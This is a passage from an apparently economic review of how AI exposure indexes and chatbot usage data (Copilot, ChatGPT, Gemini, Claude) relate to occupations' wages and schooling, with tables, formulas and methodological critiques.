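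The calibrated index is a weighted average of the models' ratings, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A weighted average of numbers between 0.205 and 0.369 cannot be as low as 0.067, so the closest fit puts the most weight, 51%, on the model with the lowest ratings, Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of the other models received no weight.

A conservative rater lowers scores everywhere, and a cut of similar size removes a larger share of a low score. If one job scores 0.6 and another 0.2, subtracting 0.1 from both raises the ratio between them from 3 to 5. Calibration had a similar effect in the no-context version, lowering the score of the lowest-paid fifth by 0.12, or nearly half, and that of the highest-paid fifth by 0.09, or about an eighth.

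People use Claude mostly for computing and other knowledge work, so most tasks in low-paid physical and service jobs have a zero. AI cannot do some of these tasks, but others have a zero because the workers use a different tool or have not tried one. The fitting procedure cannot tell these cases apart directly, and it gives more weight to models that assign low scores wherever Claude's users are absent. Mouchel and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by giving a zero less weight when the seven models rated the task as exposed. When they removed this adjustment, Qwen3's weight rose to 61%. When they instead balanced the numbers of used and unused tasks, its weight fell to 3%.

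One argument for calibration is that, with context, it raises the correlation between the index and Anthropic's occupation scores from 0.66 to 0.69. But the order of occupations hardly changes, so the gain comes from the spacing between scores. The comparison also favors calibration, because the occupation scores summarize the same task-level figures that the researchers fitted. Mouchel and colleagues repeated the fit while holding out each occupation's own tasks and again got 0.69. This rules out simple copying but not a bias toward the kind of work done on the platform.

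A test without Anthropic's data does not identify the right gradient either. Tomlinson and colleagues had classified tasks as physical or non-physical, and Mouchel and colleagues measured how often a non-physical task scored higher than a physical one. This happened 82% of the time with the 2023 ratings and about 91% of the time with the no-context version, both before and after calibration. Yet the no-context version's ratio between the top and bottom fifths was 2.9 before calibration and 4.7 after. Two indexes can therefore separate desk work from physical work equally well and still differ greatly in how much exposure varies with wages. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version with context and no calibration, whose ratio is 3.9, for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

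### Nine raters and British workers

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They used nine models from three companies, including successive versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. Each rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, in 25 broad groups of British occupations.

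Their rule counts an activity as exposed if AI would save a quarter of the time, whereas the 2023 rule required half. It also has the model assign a probability to each of the four categories instead of picking one. Exposure through software or image tools gets half credit, so an activity with a 40% chance of direct exposure, a 40% chance of exposure through those tools, and a 20% chance of no exposure scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

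Henseke and colleagues then weighted the scores by how important each activity was to 5,784 workers in a national skills survey from 2023 and 2024. This gives each worker a separate score, so two people in one occupation can differ. They ranked the workers from least to most exposed and averaged the positions within four skill groups:

| Skill group | Average percentile | Range across the nine raters |
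|---|---|---|
| Higher managers, professionals, technicians | 69th | 66.5–71.7 |
| Lower managers, associate professionals, clerical workers | 65th | 62.2–68.2 |
| Skilled trades, personal services, sales | 29th | 27.0–30.6 |
| Operatives, elementary and customer service jobs | 14th | 12.0–15.3 |

The order resembles the American one, but most of the difference appears to be between the two upper groups and the two lower ones. The upper groups are 37 percentile points higher, and the gap is at least 31 points for every rater. The two upper groups are about four points apart, and two of the nine raters reverse their order. The activities explain much of the larger gap. Reading and writing long documents rank near the top for every rater, and physical strength and stamina rank last.

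Exposure also rises with workers' own schooling. Graduates score about 25 points higher than people whose highest qualification is at secondary level, who score about 12 points higher than those with less. When Henseke and colleagues compared workers within the same detailed occupation, the graduate gap shrank to 2.7 points. Graduates are more exposed mainly because of the jobs they hold, but the study's design leaves limited room for any other result. The models rated activities for whole groups of occupations, so workers in the same job can differ only in which activities they call important.

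The raters' rankings were much more similar than their scores. The correlation between any two raters' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another, even though all nine models followed the same instructions. A newer version of one company's model could differ as much from its predecessor as from a competitor's model. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which kinds of work are more exposed than of how many workers are exposed.

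Changing the time threshold has a similar effect. Requiring a saving of half the time instead of a quarter cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of workers stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.91. Changing the form of the question altered the ranking more. When one model used the original 2023 instructions, which ask for a single category, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with its own ratings under the new rule. That is lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

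Their data also give some guidance on δ. The survey asked whether people used AI software at work, and the researchers estimated how strongly that use rose with direct exposure and with exposure that needs more software. For their main rater, use rose about a third as much with the second kind as with the first, which would put δ near 0.33. The estimate is imprecise, and the uncertainty range includes 0.5 for six of the nine raters. Scores built with either value predicted use almost equally well.

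Agreement among nine models is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent experts, because the models learned from overlapping text, including years of commentary on the jobs AI is likely to change. If that commentary is wrong about some kind of work, all nine could repeat the error, and averaging their ratings would not remove it. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a shared bias.

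### A rule based on what makes tasks hard for machines

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, replaced the question of time saved with criteria based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people, such as walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, while tasks hard for people, such as advanced mathematics, are often easy for machines. Three language models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four features: how much people differ in their ability at the task, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage.

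Exposure again largely rose with pay. Management, science and technical occupations scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction scored lowest. Across 681 occupations, the index correlated at 0.72 with the 2023 scores. Since the new rule doesn't use δ or a time threshold, the positive gradient doesn't depend on either. But language models still did the rating, and one of the three returned usable answers for only about 60% of tasks. Schaal also describes the link between wages and hard-to-verbalize skill as positive in some places and negative in others, so that part of the index is a poor basis for conclusions about pay.

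### Rating the same tasks for newer AI

Measuring how exposure changes as AI improves requires more than one set of ratings. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rated the same tasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and agents that carry out several steps on their own.

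They first had a model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into about five subtasks each, with a share of the task's time for each subtask. Three models then judged every subtask at every stage. They estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask alone to a professional standard, and whether people keep an advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. With each answer as a percentage of the task's time, the score is an average:

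score = [time saved + share AI could finish alone + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)] ÷ 3

Preparing a tax return shows how the three parts of the score change. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated that, before generative AI, AI could save 21% of the time and finish none of the work alone, while people had an advantage on 80% of it. The score averages the time saved, the share AI can finish alone, and the share on which people have no advantage, so it is (21 + 0 + 20) ÷ 3, or about 14. Chatbots raise it to 19. Reasoning models raise it to 43, mainly because people lose their advantage in reviewing documents and computing the tax. With agents, the time saved reaches only 55%, but AI can finish 80% of the work alone, and the score rises to 72.

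Across all occupations, the three models' average score rose from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Scores for office and administrative support rose by 41 points from the first stage to the last, about as much as those for business, legal and engineering occupations. Scores rose the most for computer and mathematical occupations, by 53 points on average.

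Dominski and colleagues divided workers into quarters by how much their occupation's score had risen. In the top quarter, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree, against 89% in the bottom quarter. Average pay is about $46 an hour in the top quarter and $21 in the bottom one. The positive gradient is still strong, but it leaves more than a third of the workers in the top group outside the usual picture of exposed graduates. (The ranking uses the rise in exposure, so these are not necessarily the occupations with the highest scores today.)

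Pay is only loosely related to how much an occupation's exposure score rose. Scores rose by 58 points for medical transcriptionists, who earn about $14 an hour, and by 57 points for software developers, who earn $52. They rose by less than 10 points for roofers, who earn $18, and cement masons, who earn $23.

The size of these increases depends on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge each task as a whole, its average score for the agent stage fell from 47 to 33, though the ranking of tasks remained similar, with a correlation of 0.84. The models also disagreed most about how much agents add, and this is the stage where the three companies' descriptions of their own products have had the least time to be tested in ordinary workplaces. All three models rated the earlier stages in 2026, so those ratings may reflect later developments.

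### Where clerical work ranks

Clerical jobs matter for the schooling gradient because many need only a high school diploma. Job Zone 2 mixes them with many manual and service jobs that have little exposure to language models, so the zone's average understates clerical jobs' exposure.

The studies differ on how exposed clerical work is. In Mouchel and colleagues' index with context and calibration, office and administrative support is one of the groups that fall furthest below the 2023 ratings. In Dominski and colleagues' work, it gains almost as much exposure as the professions. Both results can hold, because Dominski and colleagues compare agents with the machine learning of earlier years, while Mouchel and colleagues compare two sets of generative AI ratings. Part of the difference probably also comes from how the rules treat company systems. A customer service worker, for example, often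 needs live account records. Mouchel and colleagues put help that depends on a special connection to such records in the middle category, which scores δ, whereas the agent that Dominski and colleagues describe can query databases and call other software itself.

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the International Labour Organization's worldwide index of occupations, which ranks clerical occupations as the most exposed. If this ranking is right, exposure rises with schooling from manual jobs to office jobs and then falls toward the professions, a fall that a single correlation between schooling and exposure can hide.

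Suppose manual, clerical and professional jobs have exposure scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, and need one, two and three units of schooling. If each group employs a third of the workforce, the correlation between schooling and exposure is about 0.6. If manual jobs make up only a fifth and the other two groups split the rest equally, the correlation falls to about 0.4. Studies of two countries could therefore find different schooling gradients even if AI can do the same things for a given job in both.

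## Evidence from Copilot and other general chatbots

Researchers can check predicted exposure against chatbot records, which come from what people actually ask AI to do. The most detailed comparison of these records with pay and schooling is by Tomlinson and colleagues, a Microsoft team that published its Copilot scores in 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026. They found that an occupation's score is only weakly related to its wage. Researchers at Google have since reported that use of Gemini, Google's chatbot, varies sharply with wages. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how the teams match conversations to occupations.

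### User goals and AI actions

The Microsoft team studied conversations that people in the United States had between January and September 2024 with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot linked to Microsoft's search engine. They drew two samples of about 100,000 conversations each. One was random and supplied most of the results. The other contained only conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which the team used to check how well Copilot had done.

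For each conversation, the researchers recorded the user goal, which is what the person wants to get done, and the AI action, which is what Copilot does in response. When someone asks how to print a document, the user goal is operating office equipment, and the AI action is training a person to use it. The goal counts toward occupations that operate office equipment, and the action counts toward occupations that train people. In 40% of conversations, the user goal and the AI action had no work activity in common.

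The choice between goals and actions changes which jobs look exposed. Fast-food cooks rank at the 83rd percentile of occupations when the score counts only user goals, because many people ask for help with cooking, but at the 4th when it counts only AI actions, because Copilot can't prepare food. Human resources specialists rank higher on actions (80th percentile) than on goals (53rd). The AI actions don't show whether companies automated any work, because the researchers had no data on what employers did with the technology.

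To match conversations to work, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize each goal and action in the style of an O\*NET entry, then label whether each of the 332 intermediate work activities fit. A conversation that fits four activities adds a quarter of a conversation to each. The researchers used activities instead of tasks because a chat rarely reveals the user's job. O\*NET's one intermediate activity for programming applies to data scientists, web developers, database architects and about 30 other occupations, so every programming conversation counts toward all of them, whatever the user's job.

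To test the matching, three of the researchers labeled 195 conversations by hand and held out 100 of them until they had finished tuning the system. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 100 test conversations, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.58 for pairs of researchers, and between 0.34 and 0.53 for the model and each researcher. The researchers knew the project well but often disagreed about whether an activity described a conversation, so the scores contain a fair amount of noise.

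### How the score works

For user goals, an occupation's score is a sum over all its work activities:

user-goal score = sum of (share of the job × covered × completion rate × scope)

An activity's share of the job comes from O\*NET's importance and relevance ratings, and an occupation's shares add up to 1. "Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of all activity in the sample, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is the share of conversations with that activity in which a model classified Copilot as having finished the user's task.

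Scope is the share of conversations in which Copilot showed an ability that would help with at least a moderate part of the activity, wherever people do it. Copilot shows that it can do a large part of what editing involves when it edits a report, but very little of what biological research involves when it explains what a mitochondrion is, even though it answers the question.

The researchers compute the same sum for AI actions and average the two. Interpreters and translators have the highest score of any occupation:

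| Factor | Meaning | Interpreters and translators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the job in covered activities | 0.98 |
| Completion | Average completion rate | 0.88 |
| Scope | Average scope | 0.57 |
| AI applicability score | 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.57 | 0.49 |

Multiplying the three averages gives roughly the right score for interpreters because nearly all their activities are covered. For customer service representatives, the result is too low. Their averages of 0.72, 0.90 and 0.59 multiply to 0.38, but their score in the 2025 version is 0.44. One reason is that the averages include activities below the threshold, which tend to have narrower scope. The actual formula gives those activities a zero, so their low scope doesn't reduce what the other activities contribute to the score.

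The absolute figures depend heavily on the choice of a 0.05% threshold. If an activity needed 1% of all use to count, almost no American workers would have half their work covered, but at 0.01% almost all of them would. The researchers therefore use the scores to rank occupations, and the ranking changes little across thresholds.

User ratings give some support to the completion rates. Across work activities, the share of thumbs-up clicks correlated with the completion rate at 0.83 for user goals and 0.76 for AI actions. Writing, editing and looking things up did well on both measures, while data analysis and visual design did badly. Art and design workers have 69% of their work covered but a completion rate of only 68%, compared with about 90% for most occupations. Many analysts and engineers are well paid, so Copilot's poor results on data analysis in 2024 probably lowered scores in the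 upper part of the wage range.

### Scores by wage and schooling

The employment-weighted correlation between an occupation's score and its wage is 0.13 in the October 2026 version of the paper, up from 0.07 in the 2025 version. At least two things changed between the versions. The later one uses wage data for 2023 instead of May 2024, and its score now takes into account whether an AI model classified tasks as physical or non-physical. The two correlations alone are not enough to tell which change caused the increase.

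The difference matters little for the main finding, since wages account for less than 2% of the variation in scores in either version. In the 2025 version, the correlation rises to 0.13 when the highest-paid occupations are excluded, and it also rises when every occupation is counted equally. The correlation with wages in that version was slightly stronger for AI actions (0.10) than for user goals (0.05).

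The scores by occupational group, also from the 2025 version, show why pay is such a poor guide:

| Occupational group | AI applicability score | Workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.32 | 13.3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.29 | 18.2 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.24 | 10.1 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.18 | 13.1 |
| Management | 0.14 | 10.4 |
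| Legal | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.12 | 9.3 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.08 | 6.2 |
| Healthcare support | 0.05 | 7.1 |

Sales and office jobs employ about a fifth of the workers in the study. They have relatively low wages and some of the highest scores, which lowers the employment-weighted correlation between wages and scores. Managers, lawyers and doctors also lower it, because they have high wages but score below food service workers.

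Among individual occupations, telemarketers and concierges score 0.40, hosts and hostesses 0.37, and counter and rental clerks 0.36. Data scientists (0.36) and personal financial advisors (0.35) score no higher than the clerks. The lowest scores include those of oral surgeons (0.03) and prosthodontists (0.02), the dentists who fit crowns and dentures, as well as nursing assistants (0.03) and dishwashers (0.02). A job can score low because it involves moving plates or operating on a jaw, and those two kinds of work pay very differently.

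Tomlinson and colleagues grouped occupations by the education requirement that workers in each occupation named most often in O\*NET's surveys. In the 2025 version, the average score, weighted by employment, was 0.27 for occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree and 0.19 for those that require less. The gap was larger in the 2023 predictions by Eloundou and colleagues, whose human raters gave bachelor's-level occupations more than twice the beta of those requiring a high school diploma.

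Many workers in jobs that need no degree still have higher scores than the typical worker in a job that needs one, largely because sales and office jobs score high. As with wages, the gap in average scores between the two groups was clearer for AI actions than for user goals, which include many activities, such as cooking, that require little formal schooling.

### Agreement with predictions

The Copilot scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 predictions, which rises to 0.91 across the broad occupational groups. One measure still has a clear wage gradient and the other almost none, which is possible because the correlation between two scores only loosely limits how each relates to a third variable such as wages.

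If *a* is the correlation between the Copilot scores and the predictions, and *b* is the correlation between the Copilot scores and wages, then the correlation between the predictions and wages must lie in this range:

*a* × *b* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

With *a* at 0.73 and *b* at 0.13, the correlation between the predictions and wages could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.77, provided that all three correlations use the same occupations and weights. The predictions could therefore fall with wages, rise strongly with them or do neither, and still agree this well with the Copilot scores.

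Much of the agreement between the two measures probably comes from the divide between desk work and physical work. Both put writers near the top and roofers near the bottom. Pay varies a great deal within desk work and within service work, so small disagreements between the measures there can change the wage gradient. The Copilot scores are higher than the predictions for passenger attendants and school bus monitors, but also for market research analysts. They are lower for some small, specialized occupations, whose activities come up too rarely in conversations to pass the 0.05% threshold even when a language model could do them well.

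The comparison also uses alpha, the narrowest of the 2023 predictions, while the wage result that Eloundou and colleagues emphasized came from beta. Beta gives half credit for tasks that need additional software, which raises the exposure score of a job that depends on company databases, but a free chatbot in 2024 had no access to those databases.

Random errors in the Copilot scores are unlikely to explain their weak correlation with wages. Such errors do shrink a score's correlation with anything else, but a very noisy score could not reach a correlation of 0.73 with a separate set of ratings. Purely random errors can have shrunk the wage correlation by 27% at most, so without them it would be no higher than 0.13 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.18. This limit does not apply to errors that favor some kinds of jobs, and the Copilot data probably contain several.

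### Errors that may favor low-paid jobs

Leisure use is the most obvious source of such errors. The researchers could not tell whether a person asking for a recipe was a chef planning a menu or someone making dinner. They argue that guessing the most likely setting would make it look as if chefs and video game testers never used AI, so they counted every conversation. As a result, cooks in private households rank at the 97th percentile on user goals, and athletes at the 82nd. Home life involves cooking, shopping and caring for animals much more than corporate law, so leisure use probably raises the scores of low-paid occupations more than those of well-paid ones.

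Generic activities have a similar effect. O\*NET's "Provide general assistance to others" covers both Copilot giving people information and passenger attendants helping travelers on trains and buses. Passenger attendants have the third-highest score of any occupation, at 0.47. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that assistance means something different in the two settings. For example, a chatbot can tell a passenger when the train arrives but can't lift a suitcase.

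Neither problem proves that the true wage gradient is steep. The conversations also date from 2024, when chatbots were worse at analyzing data and writing code than they are now, which would lower the scores of some well-paid occupations. All of the conversations come from a single product, too. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people used Copilot much less than Claude for computing and mathematics, perhaps because Copilot was tied to a search engine.

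### Copilot inside companies

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reduces the problem of leisure use by using data from a product that employers buy. It applied the same matching method to 105,000 conversations from one week in February 2026. The conversations were between users at companies around the world and the chat version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read an employee's work files, emails and meeting transcripts. Between 82% and 89% of the use was for work.

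Groups of information jobs again scored higher than groups of physical jobs, at 0.40 or more compared with 0.25 or less. Computer and mathematical occupations scored highest, at 0.64. Office and administrative support scored 0.55, the same as arts, design and media. Clerical work scored high even without most home use, which suggests that leisure was not the main reason for its high score in the 2024 data.

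Counts and colleagues do not report how their scores correlate with wages or schooling, and the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The score for computer and mathematical occupations rose from 0.30 to 0.64, but the product, the users and the model that classified the conversations all changed. Some of the increase could reflect better AI, and some could come from a narrower range of users doing similar office work.

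Their results also show a weakness in scoring occupations through activities. Editing documents accounted for 22% of user goals, far more than its share of work in the banking, consulting and manufacturing companies they examined. Few jobs there list editing as an official duty, but many people edit something most days. When a bank manager uses Copilot to edit a memo, the conversation raises the score of editors and proofreaders, but it raises the score of bank managers only if O\*NET lists editing among their activities. The scores of well-paid managers can therefore leave out their own use of Copilot.

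Because the company data included job titles, the researchers could also group prompts by occupation. Refining existing text made up 32% of prompts from people in legal and compliance jobs and the same share from people in customer support. Among people in software development and IT, it made up 17% of prompts, and programming help made up 20%. These shares describe what each group uses Copilot for, not how much the group uses it, so they cannot show whether use rises with pay.

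### The scores in official statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also used the Copilot scores as one of five sources for the exposure categories it published with its 2025–35 employment projections. BLS converted each source's scores to percentile ranks across all occupations to put them on a common scale. For each occupation, it then took the median percentile of the three measures of predicted exposure and the median of the two measures of usage, and used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations into four groups based on these two medians.

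With only two usage measures, the median is their average. An occupation at the 90th percentile on Copilot and the 30th on Claude would get a usage rank of 60, and its category would not show that the two sources disagreed. Not every source covered every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source from the other data, which affected 75 of the 831 occupations.

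TechInformed reported that 206 occupations fell into the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives. Web developers usually earn much more than customer service representatives, so the category spans a wide range of pay. The categories also combine predictions with data on use. If the "very high" group is better paid on average, the difference could come from the predictions, which mostly rise with wages, and be weak evidence about use.

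### Who uses ChatGPT, and for what

Microsoft's 2024 data contain no information about its users, but OpenAI's researchers were able to learn more about theirs. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers consumer use of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Educated users in highly paid professional occupations were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

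This finding fits the predictions better than the Copilot correlation does, but it measures how much of existing users' ChatGPT use is for work rather than their occupations' exposure. Such a gradient could appear even if ChatGPT could help with many tasks in low-paid occupations, since people in those jobs may have no computer at hand during a shift. The finding also concerns users' own schooling, not the education their jobs require.

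Work is also a shrinking part of consumer ChatGPT use. In *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, researchers at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business report that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. If consumer use of Copilot moved in the same direction, repeating the 2024 study without filtering for work would give results that depend even more on what people do outside work.

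The ChatGPT data also suggest that people in very different jobs want similar help. David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that educators used ChatGPT most for documenting and recording information, ahead of teaching, while people in sales used it most for making decisions and solving problems, ahead of selling. He called the use "so general that it applies to every job." If teachers mostly use AI for paperwork, searching the logs for teaching will miss much of their use. Editing poses the same problem in the Microsoft 365 data.

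In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked accounts on ChatGPT's business version to workers' roles through March 2026. They found active use across job functions and levels of seniority, with especially heavy use among early-career workers. Junior staff usually earn less than senior staff in the same company, so within companies that have bought the tool, heavier use does not simply follow higher pay. Seniority does not indicate an occupation's pay, though, since a junior analyst may earn more than an experienced receptionist.

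### Gemini use by occupational pay

The Google study provides the clearest evidence linking generative AI use to higher-paid work. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, the AI version of Google Search and the free tier of Gemini's developer service. They first used a classifier to separate work from other use. Non-work conversations made up 86% of the total outside the developer service. They then grouped similar work conversations and matched each group to an O\*NET occupation and task.

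Across American occupations, 1% higher median earnings were associated with more than 2.5% more intensive use of Gemini. The median salary across occupations, weighted by Gemini conversations, was about $83,000, roughly $20,000 above the national median. Use also rose with education, and the link with earnings remained after controlling for occupations' educational attainment.

Sales jobs rank very differently in the Copilot and Gemini data because the two companies' methods differ. Sales is the highest-scoring group in the 2025 Copilot scores, but in the Gemini data it is among the groups with the smallest share of use relative to employment, and retail salespeople and cashiers are among the most under-represented occupations. Tomlinson and colleagues count a Copilot conversation toward sales jobs whenever the user gets the kind of information a salesperson might provide. Iscenko and colleagues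 count a Gemini conversation only when it looks like sales work, and few do. The Copilot score is therefore closer to a measure of which jobs AI could be relevant to, and the Gemini figure is closer to a measure of which jobs people use it for. Low-paid service work can rank high on one and low on the other without either being wrong.

The figures also measure different things, since Microsoft's 0.13 is a correlation and Google's 2.5 is a slope. Use could rise steeply with pay on average and still vary so much among occupations with the same wage that the correlation is weak.

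Some features of the Google data probably exaggerate the slope. The researchers count a developer's automated request the same as a question typed into the app, which gives extra weight to programming, a well-paid field. They also infer occupations from the content of conversations, and they warn that results are less certain for detailed occupations than for broad groups. The sample comes from the weeks around the American tax deadline, which may have inflated their estimate of use by accountants. However, it leaves out Google's office software and paid business connections, where much professional use may occur.

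Even where well-paid workers use AI heavily, they may use it mostly for the less demanding parts of their jobs. In the median occupation with use above the study's minimum, people used Gemini for 21% of the tasks. Iscenko and colleagues also rated tasks by the expertise they need, and found relatively more use for tasks at the lower and middle levels than at the top.

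## Evidence from Claude conversations

Google's researchers found that Gemini use rises with an occupation's pay. Use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also rises with pay but peaks before the best-paid jobs. Software work accounts for much of that peak, and Claude's users are an unusually technical group. Anthropic's "observed exposure" score combines its usage records with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so it is a weaker check on predictions than it first appears.

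### Matching each conversation to one task

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, February 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, draws on more than four million conversations. Its results on pay and schooling come from one million of these, held on the free and Pro versions of Claude during one week of December 2024. The researchers left out business customers.

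The researchers first used a small version of Claude to identify conversations that might involve an occupational task, and dropped the rest. Claude then assigned each remaining conversation to one of 12 broad groups of tasks, then to a narrower group within it, and finally to a single O\*NET task from a list of 19,530. When several occupations shared a task, the researchers split its conversations equally among them.

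Tomlinson and colleagues instead matched Copilot conversations to work activities, which dozens of occupations can share. Bick and colleagues argue that measures built from chat logs tend to put too many conversations into such generic activities. Matching to O\*NET tasks reduces the problem because most tasks belong to a single occupation, but it requires guessing between similar tasks. Business teachers and computer science teachers, for example, have almost identical grading tasks. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and accepted the assigned broad group in 95% of cases and the exact task in 86%.

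To protect privacy, the researchers discarded any task with fewer than 15 conversations or five user accounts. Like the threshold in the Copilot study, this rule probably lowers the figures for small, specialized occupations, many of which need an advanced degree. The match also identifies the kind of work but not who is doing it. About 23% of the conversations that passed the first screen were not for work.

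### Where use peaks

Handa and colleagues plotted each occupation's share of conversations against its median wage. Use peaked in the upper quarter of wages, among occupations such as computer programmers and web developers, and was much lower at both ends of the wage range. Physical jobs ranked low regardless of pay, as in the Copilot scores. Waiters and anesthesiologists were among the least represented.

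Schooling gave a similar shape. The table compares each Job Zone's share of conversations with its share of occupations:

| Job Zone | Share of conversations | Share of occupations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 12.1% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 16.5% | 17.6% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 54.5% | 36.3% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 19.4% | 33.4% | 0.58 |

Only Zone 4, where most jobs call for a bachelor's degree, has more conversations than its number of occupations would suggest.

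The drop in Zone 5 is less certain than it looks because the comparison counts occupations, not workers. O\*NET splits some highly educated professions into many occupations and lists 37 kinds of postsecondary teacher, for example. Zone 4 received 2.8 times as many conversations as Zone 5, but if it also employs at least 2.8 times as many people, use per worker doesn't fall from Zone 4 to Zone 5. The wage plot has a related weakness because it shows each occupation's total use, which can be high in a large occupation even if few of its workers use Claude.

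Software work accounts for much of the peak. Computer and mathematical occupations received 37.2% of conversations, although they employ only about 3.4% of American workers. Handa and colleagues do not show the wage curve without these occupations, but their figures allow a rough calculation for schooling. If every computing conversation belonged to Zone 4, the zone's other occupations would account for 27% of the remaining conversations (17.3 of 62.8 percentage points). That is below the zone's 36% share of occupations, so the ratio of the two shares would fall from 1.50 to about 0.76.

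This is an extreme case, because some computing jobs are in other zones and taking computing out of the list of occupations would also lower the 36%. Still, without computing, which employs about one worker in thirty, the peak at the bachelor's level could shrink a great deal or disappear.

### The schooling that Claude's tasks need

In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated the schooling needed for individual tasks. Official figures give an education level for each occupation but not for each task, so the researchers trained a model to predict years of schooling from a task's wording, using the occupation-level figures as the target. Legal secretaries, for example, need only a high school diploma, or 12 years of schooling, but the model's estimate is 17.7 years for their task of searching databases for relevant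 laws and court decisions, because the description reads like lawyers' work.

By this estimate, the average task in the American economy needs 13.2 years of schooling, and the average task that appears in Claude conversations needs 14.4. Both averages weight tasks by employment rather than by how often people bring them to Claude, so correcting software errors gets no extra weight for making up 6% of Claude use in November 2025. The volume of coding therefore can't explain the 1.2-year gap, though it may explain the peak by Job Zone. The gap does depend on which tasks appear in the data, and 15 conversations out of a million were enough for a task to appear.

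The January edition also adjusted for how often Claude succeeds. Claude judged the outcome from the transcript and rated 67% of chats as successful. The success rate fell only slightly with schooling, from 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education to 66% for college-level ones. The estimated speedup rose more sharply, from about ninefold for requests that take 12 years of schooling to understand to twelvefold for those that take 16. Work that requires more schooling still had larger time savings after the estimates were discounted for failures.

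Anthropic used the success rates to calculate what it calls effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

effective coverage = sum of (task's share of working time × success rate), over tasks that appear in Claude conversations

This changes which jobs look exposed. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the conversations, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time, and Claude does it well. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. Radiologists and medical transcriptionists also move up because Claude covers their most time-consuming tasks. Microbiologists move down because the half of their tasks that Claude covers does not include the laboratory research that takes the most time.

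Radiologists are among the best-paid workers and medical transcriptionists among the lower-paid, so the adjustment doesn't simply favor one end of the wage scale. The adjustment also relies on Claude's unverified judgment of its own work. Users choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid requests they expect to fail, which would overstate its success rate for the job as a whole. Some conversations about reading a scan may also come from patients rather than radiologists.

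### What removing those tasks would do to a job

To see how jobs would change without the tasks that people bring to Claude, Anthropic's researchers then removed those tasks from each occupation and averaged the schooling needed for the rest. The removed tasks tend to need more schooling, so the remaining work in most occupations needs less on average. The researchers call this effect deskilling.

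For travel agents, for example, the exercise removes planning and selling tour packages (13.5 years of schooling) and computing the cost of a trip (13.4), but leaves issuing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5). If these four tasks were the whole job and took equal time, the average would fall from 12.6 years to about 11.8. Technical writers and several kinds of teacher also lose their more demanding tasks. Real estate managers, by contrast, lose routine work, such as keeping sales records (12.8) and comparing rents with the market (12.6), but still secure loans, negotiate with architects and meet with boards.

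The exercise makes the strong assumption that a task drops out of a job once people use Claude for it. In 52% of chats in the same data, the person worked through the task with Claude. Claude also fails most often on the most complex tasks, so skilled workers may spend more of their time checking its output. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may want more of it.

The schooling estimates are also an imperfect measure of expertise. They rate wiring circuit breakers, for example, as needing little education, although electricians need considerable expertise to do it. The analysis is therefore better evidence of what work people bring to Claude than of how their jobs will change.

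### Observed exposure and its formula

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Claude records with predictions to estimate which occupations AI is most likely to disrupt. They used data from August and November 2025. The records cover chats and the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software. The score works as follows:

observed exposure = sum of (task's share of working time × covered × type of use)

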